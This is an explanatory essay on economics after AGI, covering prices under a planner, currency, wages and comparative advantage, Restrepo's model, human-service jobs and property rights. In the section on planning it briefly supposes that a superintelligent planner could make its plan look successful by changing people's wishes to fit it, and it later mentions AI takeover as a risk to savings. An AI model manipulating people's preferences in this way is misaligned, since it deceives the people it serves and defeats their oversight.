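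Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argues that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is half-empty or which machine is idle, and that no central authority ever has all of it. Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. For example, when a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why the price rose.

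Hayward argues in *Hayek's Central Thesis at 80* that no amount of data collection or computing power could give a planner the knowledge it lacks. This goes too far for knowledge about ships and machines, which can now report their own spare capacity, but it is more convincing for knowledge about what people want.

Hayek also wrote that even a single mind with all the facts would have to use "rates of equivalence" between resources, which limits how far any planner could do without prices. Suppose a planner has 100 units of energy and 80 of land. A tonne of food takes 1 unit of energy and 2 of land, while a unit of computing takes 2 of energy and 1 of land. The planner values a tonne of food at 4 points and a unit of computing at 5. The best plan produces 20 tonnes of food and 40 units of computing, for a total of 280 points. One more unit of energy would raise the total to 282 and one more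 unit of land would raise it to 281, so an extra unit of energy is worth two of land.

A unit of energy is therefore worth 2 points and a unit of land 1. Economists call these numbers *shadow prices*. The planner can use them to judge a small new project without recalculating the whole plan. For example, a project that takes 3 units of energy and 1 of land is worth doing only if it yields at least 7 points. A superintelligence that ran the world would probably calculate something similar, but nobody would pay these prices or earn anything from them.

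The 4 and the 5 were inputs to the calculation. If the planner valued food at 5 and computing at 4, land would be worth twice as much as energy, even with the same resources and technology. A planner needs to learn how much people want each thing, and someone has to decide how much each person's wants count.

Asking people what they want works badly when they lose nothing by exaggerating, because everyone will claim to badly want the house by the sea. Feeding America, a charity that supplies food banks across the United States, faced a similar problem. It used to offer donated food mainly according to need, and some food banks received more of what they already had. In 2005 it began giving each food bank an allowance of artificial currency to bid with. Food banks with plenty of local vegetables could then save up for cereal, which turned out to cost many times more per pound. The charity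 was a central planner with good intentions, and it introduced prices to learn how much each food bank valued different foods.

A superintelligence might not need the auction. It could learn people's tastes from years of conversation and perhaps notice when they exaggerate. But talking to everyone all day would also shape what they want, and the superintelligence could make the plan look successful by changing people's wishes to fit it. Lange described a milder version of this in 1967, when he wrote that the television industry had created the demand for television sets.

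Better prediction can't settle how much each person's wants should count. Markets weight people's wants by how much money they have, which few would defend as fair, and a planner has to choose other weights. Mises treated the basis for distributing goods as secondary, which it was for his argument about calculation, but it would be the main question left for a planner that can calculate almost anything.

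Prices among people are likely to survive even under a single planner, as long as it leaves them free to trade. If the planner gave everyone an equal share, people with different tastes would want to swap, and their swaps would create exchange ratios again. The planner could prevent this only by banning swaps or by matching each share so closely to its owner's tastes that nobody wanted to swap.

### What would support a state's currency

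A commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* asked why an AI would trade resources for a government's paper money when AIs surely have better ways to coordinate exchanges. People accept dollars partly out of habit, but also because they owe dollars in taxes and on loans. Income and payroll taxes bring in about 85% of American federal revenue. When a bank issues a mortgage, it credits the borrower's account with newly created money, and the borrower may then need dollars every month for thirty years to repay it. If wages disappeared, most income and payroll tax revenue would disappear too, and few people could qualify for a mortgage.

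Other debts to the state could take their place. A government that taxed AI companies in dollars, or sold permits to build robots only for dollars, would give the owners of machines a reason to obtain dollars. The commenter's AI would accept dollars because it or its owner owed them. This works only if the government can enforce the debt, so the dollar's future depends on whether the American government still has power over the people and machines that produce things.

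A currency can exist without an income tax. Kuwait and Qatar have their own currencies but do not tax personal income, since oil and gas revenue funds their governments. They are imperfect models for the United States because many of their citizens still earn salaries, mostly from the state, and because Qatar pegs its currency to the dollar, which has no comparable currency to be pegged to.

In Somalia, habit alone kept the currency in use, though it lost most of its value. After the government collapsed in 1991, people went on using its shilling notes for small purchases for decades, with no working central bank and hardly any taxes. Forgers kept adding notes until the largest denomination was worth little more than the cost of printing it.

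Forecasters disagree about whether prices would rise or fall. Pueyo expects that in the years before full abundance, governments will lose tax revenue, refuse to cut benefits, and print money instead, causing inflation and defaults. Musk expects falling prices to be the greater problem. The standard identity *MV = PY* helps to compare these forecasts. *M* is the amount of money, *V* is how many times a year it changes hands, *P* is the average price and *Y* is output. If output doubles while *M* and *V* stay the same, prices halve.

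A central bank could prevent that by doubling the amount of money, which in the United States is about $22 trillion. The first year's new money would be about $80,000 for each adult, and prices would be no higher than before. Printing money on a scale that would ruin a currency today could therefore be harmless in an economy that doubles every year. Pueyo's forecast makes more sense for a time when jobs are disappearing but output is growing only modestly.

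Falling prices also complicate Musk's claim, made on the same podcast, that only AI and robotics can solve the American debt crisis (Fortune, 2025). If output doubles and prices halve, GDP in dollars stays the same, and so does the debt as a share of GDP. Growth would reduce that share only if the central bank kept prices from falling as fast as output rose.

### Fixed dollars or a share of compute

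Suppose two people each start with a payment worth $30,000 a year. Ana's is fixed in dollars, and Ben's is a fixed share of all the compute the country produces, much like the dividend in *AI 2040*. Each year, compute production quadruples and the prices of compute and ordinary goods halve, so the dollar value of Ben's payment doubles. A waterfront home rents for $30,000 a year at the start, and its rent also doubles each year because the incomes of the people who want it double.

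After five years, ordinary goods cost 1/32 of what they did. Ana still receives $30,000, Ben's share is worth $960,000, and the home rents for $960,000. The table shows what each payment buys. It also shows what would happen to Ana if the central bank created enough money to keep the prices of ordinary goods steady. Every price and Ben's income would then be 32 times higher in dollars, but Ana's income would not.

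| Payment after five years | Ordinary goods | Compute | Waterfront home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, while prices fall | 32 times as much as at the start | 32 times as much | 11 days a year |
| Ana, if the central bank holds prices steady | The same as at the start | The same | Less than 9 hours a year |
| Ben, in either case | 1,024 times as much | 1,024 times as much | All year |

If prices fall, Ana can buy more of everything that machines can make than almost anyone alive today, but she can't afford to live by the water. If prices stay steady, she gains nothing from five years of extraordinary growth. The same law fixes her payment in both cases, so what a payment promised in dollars can buy depends on the central bank's policy.

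Ben's payment carries a different risk, because a share of compute keeps its dollar value only while total spending on new compute does not fall. If the price of compute fell to an eighth of its previous level each year instead of halving, and everything else stayed the same, his share would be worth about $940 after five years. With ordinary goods at 1/32 of their old price, he could buy no more of them than at the start, while Ana could buy 32 times as much as he could. The limits on production in *AI 2040* would reduce this risk by keeping compute scarcer.

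## Wages and jobs

The prediction that people will still have jobs after AGI can stand for any of four claims:

1. Some people work.
2. Someone pays them for it.
3. The pay covers their living costs.
4. Most people get their income from wages.

A scenario with a human doctor in 2045 supports only the first claim, but a reader can easily assume the other three because the four mostly go together today. Some can be true without the others. A retired teacher who coaches a football team works without pay, and a student with a Saturday job earns money but doesn't live on it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people with makeshift government jobs work for pay but could live on their basic income. *AI 2040* explicitly drops the fourth claim, since only 8% of its Americans are in paid work by 2036–37.

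Wages can also rise while the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, collapses. The labour share is about 60% today. In an economy twenty times as large, total wages would be two thirds higher than they are now if the share fell to 5%, but two thirds lower if it fell to 1%.

### Comparative advantage and copying

The best-known argument that people will keep paid work relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than any other producer would. In a simple example, one AI system and one person can each do the same two things, and the AI is better at both.

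| Producer | Designs per hour | Lessons per hour | What one lesson costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 | 10 | 1 design |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 designs |

Customers want 50 lessons in a ten-hour day, and as many designs as they can get. If the AI gives the lessons, it spends five hours teaching and makes 50 designs in the other five, while the person makes 10, for a total of 60. If the person gives the lessons, the AI designs all day and makes 100. Customers therefore get 40 more designs if the person teaches, even though the AI teaches faster.

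The person can also earn a good wage. If a design sells for $50, the AI's owner loses $50 in design sales for every lesson the AI gives, and would pay a person up to $50 to give the lesson instead. At five lessons an hour, the person could earn up to $250 an hour, compared with $50 from designing.

Noah Smith makes the same case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he republished with clarifications in 2026. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value per hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The compute goes to engineering, and the human sees the patient even though the AI would be five times as productive.

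Both examples depend on the better producer being in limited supply. Suppose instead that anyone can run another copy of the AI for $2 of compute an hour. Each copy can make ten designs or give ten lessons an hour, so competition pushes the price of a design or a lesson towards 20 cents. A person who teaches five lessons an hour can then earn at most $1 an hour.

Comparative advantage still holds after the copying. The person does best by teaching, and an hour of teaching still buys five designs, but it buys far less of anything that copies can't make cheaper. If rent stays at $1,000 a month, a teacher who used to earn it in four hours now needs a thousand, which is more hours than a month contains.

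### The compute ceiling on wages

In general, an employer who can use either a person or an AI won't pay the person more than the AI would cost. The highest possible hourly wage is therefore the amount of compute an AI needs to do an hour of the person's work, multiplied by the price of compute. The figures below are invented to show how widely this maximum can vary. They measure compute in chip-hours (one AI chip used for one hour) and assume a 2,000-hour working year.

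| Illustrative case | Compute for one hour of human work | Price of a chip-hour | Highest hourly wage | Highest yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap compute | 0.5 chip-hours | $0.20 | $0.10 | $200 |
| Middling | 10 chip-hours | $2 | $20 | $40,000 |
| Scarce compute | 10 chip-hours | $20 | $200 | $400,000 |

If living costs are $30,000 a year, a worker could live well in the scarce case and just get by in the middling one. In the cheap case, the wage would cover less than 1% of living costs. Those costs would also fall, since machines would make most goods. Suppose $12,000 of the $30,000 is rent, which doesn't change, and everything else becomes 99% cheaper. The worker's $200 would then pay for all the food, clothes and electricity an ordinary person uses today, and leave $20 towards the rent.

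A minimum wage wouldn't help workers much if AI could do their jobs for ten cents an hour. The American federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, so it would be illegal to pay a person that little, and employers would use the AI instead.

There is some evidence that compute is scarce. In a podcast interview in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though the world had far more chips and better ones. As AI improves, people find more valuable things to do with each chip. But the ceiling on wages also depends on how much compute a task needs, which has been falling quickly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an estimate that better algorithms improved the training of language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. If the price of a chip-hour doubles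 while the compute needed for a task falls to a tenth, the ceiling falls by 80%.

Smith argues that abundance never makes comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for compute. This holds as long as nobody can supply more compute for less than it earns. If an hour of compute is worth $2,000 and costs $2 to provide, investors will keep building data centres until the gap closes. Smith therefore relies on a bottleneck in chipmaking, citing Rock's law that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But factories' output of computing power has grown much faster than their cost, so computation became cheaper for decades while factories became more expensive.

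The introduction to the 2026 version of Smith's essay emphasises the law more, presenting the essay as an argument for some sort of limit on data centres so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land that people need. The assumption of high wages would then depend on a political decision, and everyone who wants more compute would have a reason to lobby against the limit.

Jan Kulveit takes the copying objection further in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. If future AI replaces workers in general as cheaply as today's AI replaces writers of dull advertising copy, comparative advantage is consistent with a wage one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. In the United States, that would be about $1.45 for a year of full-time work.

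Kulveit adds that frictions, such as the cost of recruiting, instructing and checking employees, could reduce the effective wage to zero. If a person saves a firm $1 of compute a day but takes $2 of compute to supervise, the firm won't hire that person even for free. Kulveit compares such workers to five-year-olds, who surely have a comparative advantage in something but whom nobody could employ in a modern office. People might be in a similar position among AIs that work at machine speed and exchange neural representations that no human can read.

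In the interview with Patel, the economist Philip Trammell said that firms today often keep people on tasks that AI could mostly do, because one unreliable step can ruin the whole product. Once AI does nearly every step quickly and well, he said, firms will have the same reason to replace the remaining people, whose slow or faulty work would hold back the rest.

None of this refutes comparative advantage as a theorem, but the theorem does not forecast pay. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* and *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* both point out, it guarantees neither the number of jobs nor their pay.

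### Land, energy and horses

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a similar conclusion from diminishing returns. He uses a standard equation in which output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*. With illustrative exponents, it might be

*Y = A × L*^0.6 *× K*^0.3 *× W*^0.1

AGI counts as labour here because it can replace people in every task. Suppose it multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000. If there are no more factories, roads or land than before, each worker has far less to work with, and the wage falls to about 6% of its old level. If factories and roads also multiply by 1,000, the wage only halves, because only land is then scarce. Doubling productivity, *A*, would then restore the original wage.

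Wages therefore depend on whether technological progress raises them faster than scarcity lowers them. Barnett thinks it could well do so for many years after AGI, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He gives about a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century. His forecast covers only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

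Horses are the usual precedent for workers being replaced by machines. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, even though horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something. Smith explains that feed had become cheaper, but keeping horses took up urban land and people's time, which had better uses once there were cars. People could lose out on energy in the same way, if the owners of AI bid up its price until others can't afford fuel or food.

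Smith expects governments to step in before that happens, which seems likely where they still answer to voters. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What about the horses* that people need not share the horses' fate. He reports that several of his critics accept that human labour will keep some value but doubt that it will pay enough to live on. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote for pensions, but these protections are for people whose wages are already too low to live on.

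### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

The most complete economic model of these questions is by Pascual Restrepo of Yale. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter for the NBER, treats the economy as a long list of types of work, each of which people or computers can do. The amount of any one type that gets done is

*X = L + Q/α*

where *L* is the human labour that goes into it, *Q* is the compute, and *α* is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. If *α* is infinite, only people can do it. AGI means that *α* is finite for every type of work on the list, including physical work, for which robots are available. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

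The model divides work into two kinds:

- *Bottleneck work* is essential to growth. Output can't keep growing unless the amount of this work grows too, or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, growing food, delivering goods, advancing science and defending the country.
- *Supplementary work* isn't. Output can keep growing while the amount of this work stays the same and its price stays within bounds. The examples include crafts, hospitality, literature, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

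Restrepo proves that computers eventually do all types of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose that every power station needs one unit of maintenance, and that at first only people do maintenance. Computers can help build 10,000 power stations, but if there are enough people to maintain only 100, the other 9,900 are useless. More maintenance is then worth a great deal and more building is worth nothing, so the owners of compute switch some of it to maintenance. For the same reason, people and AIs don't each specialize in different work, unlike the trading partners in the simplest examples of comparative advantage. When one partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price of each.

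Before AGI, compute and human skill multiply each other. If output is the square root of compute times labour, for example, then four times as much compute doubles output and also doubles what an extra worker adds. This is how machines have raised wages in the past. After all the bottlenecks are automated, a person who does one unit of work frees *α* units of compute for use elsewhere, so having that person is exactly like having *α* more units of compute. The economy can add people and machines together into a single pool. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

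*Y = A × (total compute + the compute that people save)*

where *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose there are 1,000 units of compute and ten workers who each save 5. Output is 1,050*A*, and the workers earn 50*A*, or 4.8% of it. If compute grows to 100,000 units, output is 100,050*A* and the workers still earn 50*A*, which is now 0.05%. Growth has made nobody's work less valuable, but it has stopped making it more valuable.

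Supplementary work adds another term to the equation but does not raise the ceiling on pay. Employers leave these jobs to people because people do them for less than the compute would cost. People who do only such work therefore earn less than the compute-equivalent of their skills, and if their pay rose above that level, automating the job would become worthwhile.

In the long run, the labour share falls to zero. To show the scale, Restrepo equates each person with between 10^15 and 10^18 computer operations a second, based on estimates for the human brain. Eight billion people would then equal at most about 10^28 operations a second, while one estimate of what computers could eventually reach is 10^54. But the same figures suggest that the fall may take a while. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, citing a 2023 estimate, and it would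 have to double between 13 and 23 times to match humanity's.

If a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second costs $2 an hour, the compute equivalent of one worker costs somewhere between $2 and $2,000 an hour. It is therefore unclear from the model whether people could live on their wages.

Restrepo concludes that total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it. He imagines some workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they produce and earn what they did before. If AGI had made workers as a group worth less than that, the economy could raise output by sending them there, and a competitive economy would already have done so.

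Restrepo and Barnett disagree here over land and energy. The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources, but a real zone without AGI would also need farmland and electricity, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to expand the supply of energy and even land, and notes that the total of wages and land rents would rise anyway. People who own no land would not receive those rents.

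Restrepo's result also compares a world with AGI to one with no computers at all. Thompson and colleagues are much less certain that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson that found wages tend to fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. They also question Restrepo's assumptions that workers receive the full value of what they add and that compute simply keeps growing. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–18, though the parallel chips that AI uses kept improving for longer. Slower progress would keep compute scarce, which would keep the ceiling on wages high for longer.

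Restrepo adds a version in which AGI also does science. Suppose compute grows by 20% a year, and the parameter for how quickly new ideas become harder to find is 2. Technology then grows by 10% a year and output by 30%. His equation implies that wages would rise with technology, at 10% a year. They would soon be very high by today's standards, but the labour share would still fall towards zero.

A different assumption about tasks can also preserve the labour share. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* summarises a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages keep their share of income, at least at first, if there is no limit to how complex useful tasks can be, and lose it if there is one. With no limit, there is always a harder task that AI hasn't learned, but this describes the years before AGI better than the years after it.

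Restrepo's chapter describes it as only an "intriguing possibility" that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to bother with, but Fortune (2026) reported this as his prediction. Even if it came true, the jobs not worth automating could pay very little.

### Work that people want a human to do

The compute ceiling doesn't apply to work that customers will accept only from a person. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any lack of human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. Thompson and colleagues reply that sport is different, because spectators pay to see humans struggle.

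Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks work of this kind could employ a great many people. In *What will be scarce?*, he calls it the "relational sector" and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and craftsmanship. He starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today. Food became cheap, people could only eat so much, and they spent the savings on other things. A 2021 study he cites attributes more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

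Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. When a human-made print was the only copy, bids were 44% higher than when there were many copies. For prints made with AI, the difference was only 21%, apparently because people think anyone could reproduce AI art. The experiment is good evidence that who made an object affects what people pay for it, but weaker evidence about nurses, because patients aren't bidding for a unique object.

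Nearly 50 million Americans, about 30% of those with jobs, work in the sectors Imas has in mind. Not all of that work is relational, since hospitals also employ people to handle bills and restaurants to wash dishes. But Imas argues that a job can survive even if the human part of it is small. If AI does everything for a patient except deliver the diagnosis and offer support, and people will pay extra for a doctor to do those things, the doctor still has a job.

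Customers' time also limits the number of jobs, because an hour with a therapist or a tutor takes up an hour of the customer's day. If every adult spent five hours a week with these workers, and each worker worked 25 hours a week, one adult in five would have a job. That is a lot of jobs, but far fewer than today. Performing supports fewer jobs for each hour of customers' time, because one singer can entertain thousands of people at once.

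Human-preference jobs could spread income from capital among more people, but they couldn't replace it. A barista can pay a therapist and the therapist can buy coffee, but both also buy food and electricity from the machine economy, which buys nothing from them. Patel points out that money therefore keeps flowing out of the human economy. The owners of machines, or a government that taxes them, must keep putting it back.

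Trammell agrees that the labour share could in theory stay high, and presents a simple model of this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In the model, machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only up to 1, with diminishing returns to both. Even so, if the supply of human services is fixed at 1 unit and the supply of machine-made goods grows from 1 unit to 10, the share of spending that goes to people rises from 9% to 99%, because people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them.

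He doubts this will happen, mainly because inventors keep coming up with new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People now spend it on cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Human services could also lose customers over time. Most people wouldn't go back to travelling by horse even if the ride were free, and concerts could similarly lose their audience to something more exciting at home.

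Imas answers that he is predicting only that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies, not that the labour share will be high. He points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell replies, in a comment on the essay, that today's rich choose among today's goods. Someone who had studied the richest people in medieval England would have badly misjudged how an ordinary American now spends money. Patel adds that billionaires keep most of their wealth invested. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, but his fortune is mostly in shares of Meta, which spends heavily on data centres.

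Trammell has the better argument about the labour share, but Imas may still be right about jobs. A fifth of adults could work as tutors, carers and guides even if wages made up 3% of national income, and they could live on their pay if the economy were large enough.

### Jobs that the law protects

A law that allows only people to do a job also removes the limit that the cost of compute puts on wages, because employers can't legally use AI instead. Such laws can last for decades. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, and petrol stations there still employ attendants. Oregon had a similar ban for more than 70 years before dropping it in 2023.

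About a fifth of American workers, or more than 30 million people, hold an occupational licence. Far fewer jobs would be safe from automation, because most licences restrict who may do the work without setting how many people must do it. A single licensed pharmacist could sign for a machine that fills 10,000 prescriptions a day. New Jersey's law requiring an attendant at the fuel pump protects jobs better because it requires a person to be there, as do rules that set a minimum number of nurses per ward or pilots per cockpit.

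Customers pay for these jobs through higher prices, or taxpayers do if the employer is a court or a public hospital. In a very rich economy the cost might hardly matter. But a society that can afford to pay ten million people to sit in cockpits could also afford to pay them to stay at home, so the jobs would survive only if voters or the workers themselves preferred them.

Trammell told Patel that he considers all such protections transitional, including the rules that only people may be judges, jurors or legislators. People have organised their politics in many ways, from hunter-gatherer bands to empires, and he expects more efficient AI-run systems to displace the rest. That depends on competition between states, because a country that faces no threat from its neighbours can remain inefficient indefinitely.

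### Posts of trust and accountability

Some people are paid partly because they can be held responsible for mistakes. A company that consults a lawyer wants good advice, but it also wants someone who will lose a licence or pay damages if the advice is disastrous. Imas makes this point about lawyers in the interview with Patel, and it also applies to auditors, company directors and the engineers who sign off on bridges.

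The United States has about six million firms with employees. If each needed one accountable person, that would be six million jobs, or roughly 4% of current employment. The number could easily be much smaller, because one person could sign for hundreds of firms, as professional directors in some tax havens already do. Firms would pay for these jobs out of their profits, perhaps because insurers or regulators insisted.

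It isn't clear what a human auditor's signature would be worth. An auditor who can't follow what the AI has done can't check its work, and is paid only to take the punishment if it is wrong. A firm that wants compensation would rather have an insurer, which can pay more than an individual can. Only people can be imprisoned, and the threat of prison deters cheating, but it doesn't help an honest auditor understand the accounts.

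### The labour market in 2026

AI hasn't yet caused mass unemployment. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 off the figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But the unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Average hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021, as Carbonaro reported in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). Inflation was 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less than it had a year earlier.

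Analysts disagreed about whether the November US jobs report was good or bad. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one economist who called it "awesomely strong", on the grounds that almost everyone who wants a job has one. Carbonaro quotes another who called it "a shocker". Over the year, the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 and the labour force shrank by about a million, so the number of people with jobs barely changed. Unemployment fell because fewer people were looking for work. The main reasons are probably an ageing population and lower immigration, neither of which has much to do with AI.

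Studies have found little effect of AI on jobs. Imas said in June 2026 that "you really have to squint" to see any, even among software engineers. Hiring of junior developers had fallen somewhat below its earlier trend, while demand for senior ones had, if anything, grown. He also warned that some firms may blame AI for ordinary layoffs, or cut staff just to look up to date.

These figures are very weak evidence about the world after AGI, because optimists and pessimists expect much the same labour market before it arrives. In Restrepo's model, people whose work AI can't yet do may earn a growing premium, since only they can supply something the rest of the economy needs. How their pay then changes depends on whether compute or know-how is scarce. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only once that becomes worth the cost, and pay adjusts gradually. If compute is plentiful but the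 know-how is missing, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Pay for a skill then drops suddenly when the last task that uses it is automated, perhaps from its highest level ever.

Data on what customers will pay for human involvement in a service would be more useful than another year of payroll figures. Imas proposes asking people how much they would pay for a service with every step automated, and then for the same service with a person doing one step. Nobody yet collects such data across the economy, so even the size of today's relational sector is a guess.

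## Property rights and the value of existing wealth

People who can't live on wages after AGI will have to live on what they own or on what somebody gives them. Both depend on property rights. Even a basic income comes out of someone's profits, and a government can tax those profits only if it knows who owns the machines and can make the owners pay.

In practice, a property right consists of an entry in a register, an authority that honours the entry, and force that backs the authority. Take an American with 100 shares in a car company. The company's register usually lists Cede & Co. instead of her. This firm holds most American shares on behalf of banks and brokers, and her broker's database records 100 of the car company's shares as hers. If the company declared a dividend and then refused to pay it, a court could order payment, and if the company ignored the court, officers could seize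 money from its bank account.

One part of a property right can fail while the others remain. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The registers still listed the bank as the owner, but the institutions that kept them stopped following its instructions. In 1918 the Soviet government repudiated the tsar's debts, and French families kept the worthless bonds for decades, still creditors in name. In 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a small fraction of the original claims.

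AGI may well change who decides which entries in property registers count, and if robots replace police officers and soldiers, it will change who enforces those decisions. It hardly threatens the registers themselves, which software already keeps.

### Laine's case that capital will matter more

Rudolf Laine, who expects prices to survive wherever many actors trade, also expects existing wealth to count for more after AGI than it does now. The argument has five steps:

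1. AI lets capital replace labour. Capital here means factories, data centres and software, along with the money that can buy them.
2. Money therefore buys results more reliably than it does today.
3. People who start without money lose their ways of rising, such as founding a company or making a discovery.
4. Nobody evens out the starting positions.
5. Whoever is rich when AI replaces labour keeps that advantage permanently.

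Talent is hard to buy at present because gifted people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often uninterested in the highest bid. Laine's example is Jeff Bezos, who had $4.7 billion in 2000 but whose rocket company still fell far behind SpaceX. After AGI, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a copy of the best AI rocket engineer, and an investment fund could start hundreds of companies without looking for founders. In Laine's best case, the world resembles a much richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, where everyone is comfortable but only people with old money can change anything.

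The fourth step is the weakest. Laine relies on the historian Walter Scheidel's finding that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never from peaceful political choice. But the arrival of AGI could bring a war or a revolution, as it does in some form in both endings of *AI 2027*. The conclusion also requires owners' property rights to survive, and Laine doesn't argue that they will.

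The commenter who explained "money won't matter" as a claim about saving argued that saving for AGI is a bad plan even if the economy still uses money. A war or an AI takeover could wipe out savings. The people who control AI might tax them away or reward favourites, which would make good standing with those people more important than wealth. Savings that survived might add little to their owner's comfort. Money spent today to influence the future competes with billions of dollars, but money saved for later would compete with perhaps a hundred trillion dollars of other people's savings. Laine called this reasonable and probably correct, but answered that the essay had never recommended saving. Its advice to readers was to do something ambitious while they still could, and its main subject was the leverage that people lose when their work stops mattering.

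Savings matter most to a person's own comfort in a middle range of outcomes, where existing property claims still hold but nobody shares the new wealth. Scott Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, calls the outcomes in which oligarchs rule a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty. Laine's Norway is hard to place in this range of outcomes because its poor are comfortable and lack only influence.

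### Trammell and Patel's widening gap

Laine expects the ranking of rich and poor to stay fixed. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the gap between rich and poor to keep growing. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality rises from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, so building up capital lowered its return and raised wages. Capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20% and 40%, but they expect it to rise towards 100% once robots need no workers.

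Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. However, about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, and robot companies would have little use for old houses. Company shares should do much better, but their Gini coefficient is probably well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95 even before any further divergence. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

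Fortunes would diverge because the rich save a larger share of their income and can buy into private companies that small investors can't. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If two equal fortunes grew by 25% and 20% a year, the first would be nearly eight times the size of the second after 50 years and almost sixty times after a century. Poor countries would also stop catching up with rich ones, since they have done so by giving underused workers imported equipment.

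To reduce inequality, Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on capital, applied worldwide because capital can move between countries. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can leave the existing machines where they are and put all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At a 100% return, it would have three times as much after one year. At such high returns, a tax haven could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them would raise too little to offset inequality on this scale.

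The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share could rise from 30% to 70% and then stop. For accumulation to push it to 100%, machines must keep earning enough to cover their depreciation and the return investors require for waiting, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. An investor who wants 4% a year needs a return of 9–14% on ordinary equipment, which loses 5–10% of its value annually, but 34% on AI chips if they lose 30%, an estimate that Trammell and Patel cite. Albrecht adds that while labour still matters, a tax that discourages investment leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. This is a good reason not to introduce the tax too early, but a weaker objection to introducing it once hardly anyone lives on wages.

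### Who might cancel the old claims

Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several that they leave unstated. These are that people keep owning most of the capital, that they make sensible investment decisions among minds far better than theirs, and that everyone respects private property on any scale, up to whole galaxies. Trammell and Patel themselves recommend taxing property heavily, so they don't treat it as untouchable either.

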